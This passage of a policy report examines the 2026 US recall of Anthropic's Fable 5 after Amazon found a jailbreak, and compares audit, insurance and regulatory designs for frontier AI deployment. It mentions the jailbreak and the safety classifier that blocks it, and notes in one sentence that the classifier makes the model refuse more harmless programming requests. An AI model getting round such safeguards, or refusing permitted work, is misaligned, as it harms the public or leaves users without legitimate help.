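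The government has not published its own evaluation. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, told a congressional hearing in July that the order was based on an assessment of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, was responsible for such assessments, according to S&P Global (2026). A White House official had earlier told Politico that the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings, as relayed by We Got This Covered. Both agencies could have been involved.

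Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's specialists thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had prompted the recall, though they could still have considered them too weak for a model with Fable 5's abilities.

Anthropic and the government agreed on a technical fix. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests, and says it blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless programming requests. Anthropic promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and to set aside computing power for government research. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*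 (2026) reports. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Lutnick's order restricted foreign nationals' access, but the new classifier applies to everyone, and when the controls ended, it was still unclear what Anthropic had done to keep foreign nationals out, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The simplest explanation for this mismatch is that officials wanted to stop a model they thought was unsafe, and export law was the quickest way to do it.

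A rough calculation shows how much risk the order had to remove to be worthwhile. Anthropic earned about $90 million a day on average in the first half of 2026. If the two models would have brought in a fifth of that, an 18-day suspension would have cost Anthropic about $320 million in revenue. This ignores any revenue Anthropic kept because customers switched to its older models, and any value users lost beyond the price of Fable 5. On this estimate, the order was worthwhile if it removed at least a 3.2% chance of a $10 billion attack like NotPetya. A reduction that large is plausible for a model with unique hacking abilities and no working safeguards. But if attackers could get the same help from eight other models, the order removed almost none of the risk.

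The government bore little of this burden, which fell on Anthropic, its customers, its foreign employees and, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), cybersecurity defenders in partner countries.

Amazon's role complicates both sides' arguments. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and its researchers found the weakness sooner than the public testers who had examined the safeguards before launch. Supporters of market governance expect investors to have this kind of expertise. But Amazon's warning did not persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, and only the government could force it to.

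### The legal argument over the order

Frazier judged the order by rule-of-law principles, including that people should know the rules that apply to them in time to adjust their behaviour, and that officials should act only where they have clear authority. Anthropic announced the order before the government did, and few people had expected export controls on a commercial chatbot. Frazier also argued that governments should treat like cases alike, so officials who feared models with advanced hacking abilities should have written to other developers too. An administration official told Axios that no other model reached the level of Mythos. This partly answers Frazier's objection if officials were responding to the model's overall ability, but not if they were responding to the jailbreak.

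The government's authority was also doubtful. Lawfare points out that export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the controls already clearly covered it. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

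Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they asked for his evidence and his criteria for lifting the order. They also asked whether he had followed the legal process for controlling an emerging technology, which includes public notice and review by other agencies. Kessler confirmed in July that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order. He said the law did not require such a review for this type of order, which is a letter telling a single company that it needs a licence.

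Any administration could abuse such powers. Programmable Mutter's *What the Anthropic fight says about AI regulation* notes that the previous administration also planned to use export rules, without new legislation, to control access to AI around the world, and argues that such tools give officials a lot of discretion. Anthropic supported that broader approach. It says it still wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process that Congress sets out in law.

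### Voluntary testing backed by export controls

Ten days before the Fable 5 order, President Trump ordered agencies to create the voluntary framework for government access to new models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) states that the administration aims to avoid "overly burdensome regulation".

The government gets up to 30 days with a model before the developer offers it to other trusted partners. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). At Cochrane's estimated rate of decline, a model loses about 5% of its value in 14 days, 11% in 30 days and 29% in 90 days. The review itself could cause a smaller loss, because a developer can share a model with officials while still running its own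 tests.

Early access does not protect a developer from a later recall, as Anthropic found with Fable 5. The framework depends on a threat. When a congressman asked Kessler how he could make the next company cooperate, Kessler answered that developers now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution. One person familiar with the order told Axios it amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime", because no company would want to defy the White House. OpenAI, which had let the government approve GPT-5.6's early customers, complained that such reviews were not sustainable.

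Anthropic has begun drafting a common standard for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each one on these criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it makes possible
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily someone could discover it.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same work. A standard like this would give officials a reason they could state in public. But the companies that write it would also set the threshold for action against themselves, so the government would need its own experts to check the criteria and the scores.

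### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who previously ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, leads it. The other members head the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research and engineering office and the government's personnel office, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. They report to the president and his chief of staff.

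Trump's "Super Intelligence Force" cannot approve or block a deployment. His announcement left its authority undefined, and nothing published at the time gave it a role in enforcing the companies' voluntary safety accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. It also has no member from the Commerce Department, which stopped Fable 5 and runs the government's main testing centre. Some members have considerable power in their other jobs, such as at the Federal Trade Commission, which can investigate companies for misleading customers.

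Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) describes a review of how federal agencies learn about AI break-ins, jailbreaks and other failures, which may be the group's most useful task. The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents show why this matters, since no government can respond to harm that nobody reports to it. The group also has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play in overseeing AI, which gives it until 1 February 2027 if the count starts from the announcement.

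Clayton has said "the risk of not being first is high". Unlike a pure safety regulator, a group responsible for both keeping America ahead in AI and protecting the public has a reason to tolerate risk. This could correct the excessive caution that critics expect from officials, or make the group as eager to deploy as the companies are.

American officials have shown that they can stop a model, but they have left most deployment decisions to developers. After the Fable 5 order, the Council on Foreign Relations considered it settled that the government, not companies, would determine which models are too dangerous. In the following months, however, Trump ruled out federal regulation, and OpenAI and Anthropic made the main decisions to hold back models in the autumn.

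### Whom the public trusts

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) found that 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Among AI experts, the figures were 55% and 53%. Yet 58% of the public worried more about too little regulation than too much.

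People can want more regulation and still doubt the regulator, especially if they think the alternative is worse. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project found in *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025) that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development, and 72% said independent experts should test AI systems for safety.

These surveys predate the Fable 5 order and the break-ins of 2026, either of which could have changed people's minds. They also covered regulation and testing in general. Someone who wants independent experts to test a model might still want an elected government, or the company itself, to decide what to do with the results.

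## Laws and proposals that divide the decision

Recent laws and proposals differ widely on who tests a model, who decides whether to release it and who pays for any harm. They range from a voluntary agreement that leaves nearly everything to the companies to European rules that let officials take a model off the market.

To compare these laws and proposals, suppose a developer worth $1.5 trillion expects to earn $5 billion from a new model, and its customers would gain another $2 billion beyond what they pay. The model also has a one-in-1,000 chance of helping an attacker do $10 trillion of harm to third parties. The expected harm of $10 billion exceeds the total gain of $7 billion, so society would be better off without the model. But the developer can lose no more than it owns, so it expects to lose only $1.5 billion and has a financial reason to release it. The developer suspects the danger,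 but its published safety policy does not require a test for it. Skilled outsiders who ran such a test would find the problem.

### The White House accord

The president and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Each company promised four layers of control, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026):

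- monitoring of its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

The companies will also meet to agree on standards. The accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so each company can choose and pay its own auditor. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes this part of the accord as "police yourselves".

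An auditor who checked only the developer's existing controls would probably pass the dangerous model. One who looked further could warn the board committee, but nobody outside the company could stop the release if the committee did nothing. The accord's main advantage is speed, because companies can hire auditors without waiting for a law. Illinois will not require audits of frontier developers until January 2028.

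### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

A developer has little reason to volunteer for a demanding audit unless it gets something in return. Dean Ball, a policy writer who later advised the White House on AI, proposed legal protection as the reward in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government body would license private organisations to write safety standards and certify developers that met them. Developers that chose to take part would be immune from tort claims over harm that customers caused by misusing their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The certifier could withdraw a developer's protection, and the government could revoke a careless certifier's licence.

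Immunity can lead developers to take precautions that liability would not, even though it removes one reason to be careful. Suppose a $1 billion precaution would halve the risk in the example. It would cut expected harm by $5 billion but save the developer only $750 million in expected damages, so liability alone would not persuade the developer to take it. If a certifier required the precaution in exchange for immunity, the developer would agree, because immunity would save it $1.5 billion. The model would then be worth releasing, with $7 billion in benefits against $6 billion in precautions and expected harm.

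A developer would not accept the bargain if the required precaution cost more than $1.5 billion, since it would prefer to risk the lawsuits. The bargain also depends on a strict certifier, because a lenient one would grant immunity without getting any precaution in return, and developers would have a strong incentive to choose it. Whether the certifier is strict or lenient, victims of misuse would lose their claim on the developer's $1.5 trillion.

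California considered a milder version. The first draft of its bill SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private certifiers for three years at a time, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Ohio's bill contains a similar presumption.

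The law California enacted in September 2026 has no such protection. An audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The audit report can therefore help either the developer or the victim before a jury, depending on its findings. This keeps liability intact, but it may discourage a worried developer from asking for a report.

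### California's voluntary auditors

SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs, the state-approved private assessors. An IVO must have technical expertise and be free of its client's control. The client may pay it at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending IVOs that misrepresent their work or have conflicts of interest. Developers do not have to hire an IVO before deploying a model.

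A companion law covers a wider group of auditors. From January 2029, only auditors on a state register may sell audits of the controls that companies use to comply with state AI law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the state can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a client during an audit. An earlier draft also barred them from working for the client for a year after the audit, but lawmakers dropped this.

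Both laws prohibit some conflicts of interest but let developers choose their auditors. An IVO cannot accept a bonus for a favourable report, but a disappointed client may hire someone else next year. Gujarat's factory auditors had the same incentive to please their clients, and they reported dishonestly even though the state had certified them.

Another objection is that governments know too little to supervise the supervisors. A June 2026 draft of SB 813 gave the job of setting standards to a seven-member commission. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could understand AI in healthcare, finance, infrastructure and every other field, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said of AI oversight, "There's no one in government who can get it right," as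 quoted in Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*.

Lawmakers replaced the commission with the agency, which must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This gives the state access to better knowledge, but it also lets companies help write the rules for their own auditors.

California is trying to create a supply of auditors before it requires anyone to use them. Several of its earlier AI bills, including SB 53, included mandatory audits at some stage, but none became law with that requirement. Industry groups had argued that the auditing profession was "virtually non-existent". That was partly because nobody had to hire an auditor. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she saw the new laws as a first step towards requiring more audits.

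Connecticut has also started with a pilot programme, under its bill SB 5. The trade group TechNet complained to California's legislators that Connecticut, Ohio and California were developing separate frameworks that might require incompatible practices. But separate trials could show which rules work, provided the states measure results in the same way.

None of this would stop the release of the model in the example, because a developer that suspects a problem can decline to hire an IVO and release the model anyway.

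### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois removed that option for the largest developers. SB 315 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an outside auditor every year. The governor signed it on 7 July 2026, and the audits begin in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft.

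The developer writes a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, where it has not complied, and how good its internal controls are. The auditor can see all the material reasonably necessary for the audit. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency can read the full report, and the public gets a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

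The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The developer also writes much of the standard, so an honest auditor could report that the example developer had followed its framework, even though the framework missed the danger. If the developer broke the law, it could be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The larger fine is 0.06% of what it expects to earn from the model. The law doesn't give victims a new right to sue or let anyone block a release.

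Under a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, licensed IVOs would examine each large frontier developer twice a year and assess whether its framework was adequate, as well as whether the developer had followed it. They could therefore object that the example developer's policy lacked an important test, but finding the danger would not automatically stop the release. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that a federal centre would review the findings and could refer cases to the US attorney general.

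### Private bodies that could refuse

Two other proposals could in effect let a private body veto a model. One is compulsory liability insurance. If a developer needed insurance before deployment, an insurer could block the model by refusing to cover it. Weil prefers insurers to IVOs because insurers pay for their own mistakes.

The result depends heavily on how much cover the law requires. Suppose it requires $50 billion, and the yearly risk of a claim for the full amount is one in 1,000. The insurer then expects to pay $50 million a year. But if it has to hold the whole $50 billion in reserve, and its investors want a 10% yearly return, the premium is at least $5.05 billion a year, which would stop deployment. A model ten times safer would still cost $5.005 billion a year to insure, so making the model safer would save the developer less than 1% of the premium. If the law required only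 $50 million of cover, about the most that insurers now offer, the premium would be around $5 million a year and would not stop the deployment of either model.

The other proposal is a regulatory market, which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set required outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that could achieve them. Companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would write detailed rules, inspect their clients and compete to find better methods. The government would check the results and revoke the licences of regulators that failed.

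A diligent private regulator would test the example model and refuse it. If a lax one approved ten such models, there would still be a 99% chance that no catastrophe followed, and its record would look perfect. The government therefore could not judge regulators by outcomes alone. It would have to examine their testing methods, which requires some of the expertise that the scheme was meant to find in the private sector.

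### Google's industry-funded regulator

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) addresses the shortage of expertise by proposing a regulator that could pay its staff as much as AI companies do. The industry would fund this frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), and a federal agency would supervise it. Its board would consist of independent directors and industry representatives. Google modeled FARO partly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes and enforces binding rules for American stockbrokers.

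The FARO would begin with procedural requirements. Each frontier developer would publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check whether the developer had followed it. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would attest that it had followed the framework and applied appropriate testing standards. The FARO would later develop standards for the models themselves, and auditors could test models against them.

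Google compares the FARO to bodies with binding rules, but *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, by its president of global affairs, Walker (2026), describes the audits as voluntary. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, a comparison of company policies by Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), interprets the proposal as certification by the developer rather than a government power to block. In its early years, the FARO would probably let the example model through, because the developer could show it had followed its framework. The FARO might stop the model once it had a binding standard for this danger.

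The FARO would receive audit reports confidentially, after the company had a chance to respond and plan corrections. Confidentiality would keep attackers from learning about security weaknesses, but it would also prevent customers, insurers and independent researchers from checking the auditor's work.

Google would leave most everyday harms from AI to existing law. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that this division helps the company define which harms deserve special attention. The division matters most for harms spread over many people, which existing law already handles poorly.

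### Anthropic's agency with power to block

Anthropic (2026) went further in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June. Its proposed rules would cover companies that train models using more than a set amount of computing power and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of it.

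A government agency could act if:

- the developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluations
- the evaluator was not qualified or independent enough
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, bar the developer from deploying more models until it had fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

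Anthropic also suggests ways to keep developers from choosing lenient evaluators. The government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, and a common industry fund could pay them. A similar system made Gujarat's auditors more honest. Anthropic would deny developers any immunity or legal presumption for complying, so victims could still sue.

Political misuse is the main objection to giving an agency this power. Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* recalls that David Sacks has accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. It also notes that Anthropic published its call for a blocking power only days before the government used export controls against the company. Anthropic's thresholds would exempt start-ups, which weakens the accusation that it wants to burden small competitors. But they would also exempt a small company whose model was just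 as dangerous as the one in the example.

Anthropic suggests three safeguards that lawmakers could adopt against misuse of the agency's power. They could require the agency to ask a court to impose each penalty, except perhaps in emergencies. They could require it to treat equally capable models alike. They could also limit it to acting on the listed violations rather than its own view of the risk. This last safeguard would make it harder to punish a company for its politics, but it would also leave the agency unable to act if the developer and the evaluator both missed a danger that government experts had found.

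An evaluator who tested the example model would find the danger, and the agency could respond. But the framework ties the evaluator's public review to reports that may be six months apart, so the model could be in use before the evaluator examined it. Requiring the evaluator to finish before release would prevent this, but it would also delay safe models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote the same month that governments should require tests by a qualified third party and that dangerous releases should be "blocked or reversed".

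### The European Union's powers

The European Union already has a public body that can take a model off the market. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include large-scale harm to public safety. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model's sale in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

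The Act does not make developers wait for the Commission's approval. The example developer would have a legal duty to assess the danger, whatever its own policy required. But if it ignored that duty, officials might not find out until after the release. A company with $100 billion in yearly turnover would risk a fine of $3 billion, which is less than the $5 billion it expects to earn. The threat of losing the European market would probably deter it more.

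The EU is also changing who pays for harm through new product liability rules, which cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People injured by a product can claim compensation without proving negligence, but they must still prove that it was defective and that the defect caused their injury.

### Where the designs differ

The table lists the designs roughly from most private to most public. In the last column, "existing law" means that victims can sue the developer but can recover no more than the developer and its insurers can pay.

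| Design | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Who pays the checker | Who can block deployment | Who pays for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Companies together | Auditor chosen by the company | Developer | Developer | Existing law |
| Ball's certification | Licensed private certifier | The certifier | Developer | Developer | The misuser or the victims, unless the developer was reckless |
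| California | IVOs, under state criteria | An IVO, if the developer hires one | Developer | Developer | Existing law |
| Illinois | Developer, within state rules | Outside auditor | Developer | Developer | Existing law |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer | Insurer | Developer, through premiums | Insurer | Insurer up to the policy limit, then the developer |
| Regulatory market | Government sets outcomes, private regulator writes rules | Private regulator | Developer | Private regulator | Existing law |
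| Google's FARO | The FARO, after an initial period of company frameworks | Outside auditor | Developer | Unclear | Existing law |
| Anthropic's agency | Lawmakers and developers | Independent evaluator, perhaps later the government | Developer, a common fund or government | Agency, perhaps through a court | Existing law |
| European Union | EU law | Developer, then the Commission | Developer, then the Commission | Commission, usually after release | Existing law, with strict liability for some harm to individuals |

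Most of the designs change who decides on deployment but not who pays for the harm. If the example model caused a catastrophe, even $50 billion of insurance would cover less than 1% of the harm beyond the developer's assets. A body that could refuse the model could prevent the loss, but if it approved the model by mistake, none of these designs would fully compensate the victims.

### Meta and OpenAI on the power to halt

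Meta rejects review before release, according to Pielemeier and colleagues. Mark Zuckerberg argues that the United States could lose its lead if a release is delayed by even a month. Meta would instead give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. Officials could then find some dangers earlier than they would in a review before release, which fits Toner's argument that release is a poor checkpoint. But a partly trained model may lack abilities that the finished one has, and Meta's offer would not let the government stop a release.

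OpenAI wants to make CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, the government's main testing body, but has not said whether CAISI should be able to halt a release. It wants every state law to require independent audits, though it would prefer a federal requirement. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI might well discover the danger in the example model. The developer could then withdraw it voluntarily, or the government could again look for an existing law to use against it, so the government could still influence the decision without a defined power to halt releases.

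In 2023 Microsoft proposed a regulator that would license both the most capable models and the data centres that train them. This licensing would be stricter than Anthropic's proposal, because a developer would need permission even if nobody had found a violation.

### Developers that move abroad

California, New York and Illinois apply their rules to developers that operate there, wherever their headquarters are, and EU rules also apply to models sold in Europe. A developer that moved abroad to avoid strict rules would escape them only by giving up its customers in those places. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because frontier developers will operate in those states as well as in the rest of the country.

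A developer willing to do that could still release the example model elsewhere, and an attacker who used it could harm people anywhere. Google suggests that other governments automatically accept models that the FARO has verified. This would save developers from repeating tests, but any mistake the FARO made would affect every country that relied on its verification. A model that the FARO refused could still go on sale in a country with weaker rules, unless governments also agreed to honour each other's refusals.
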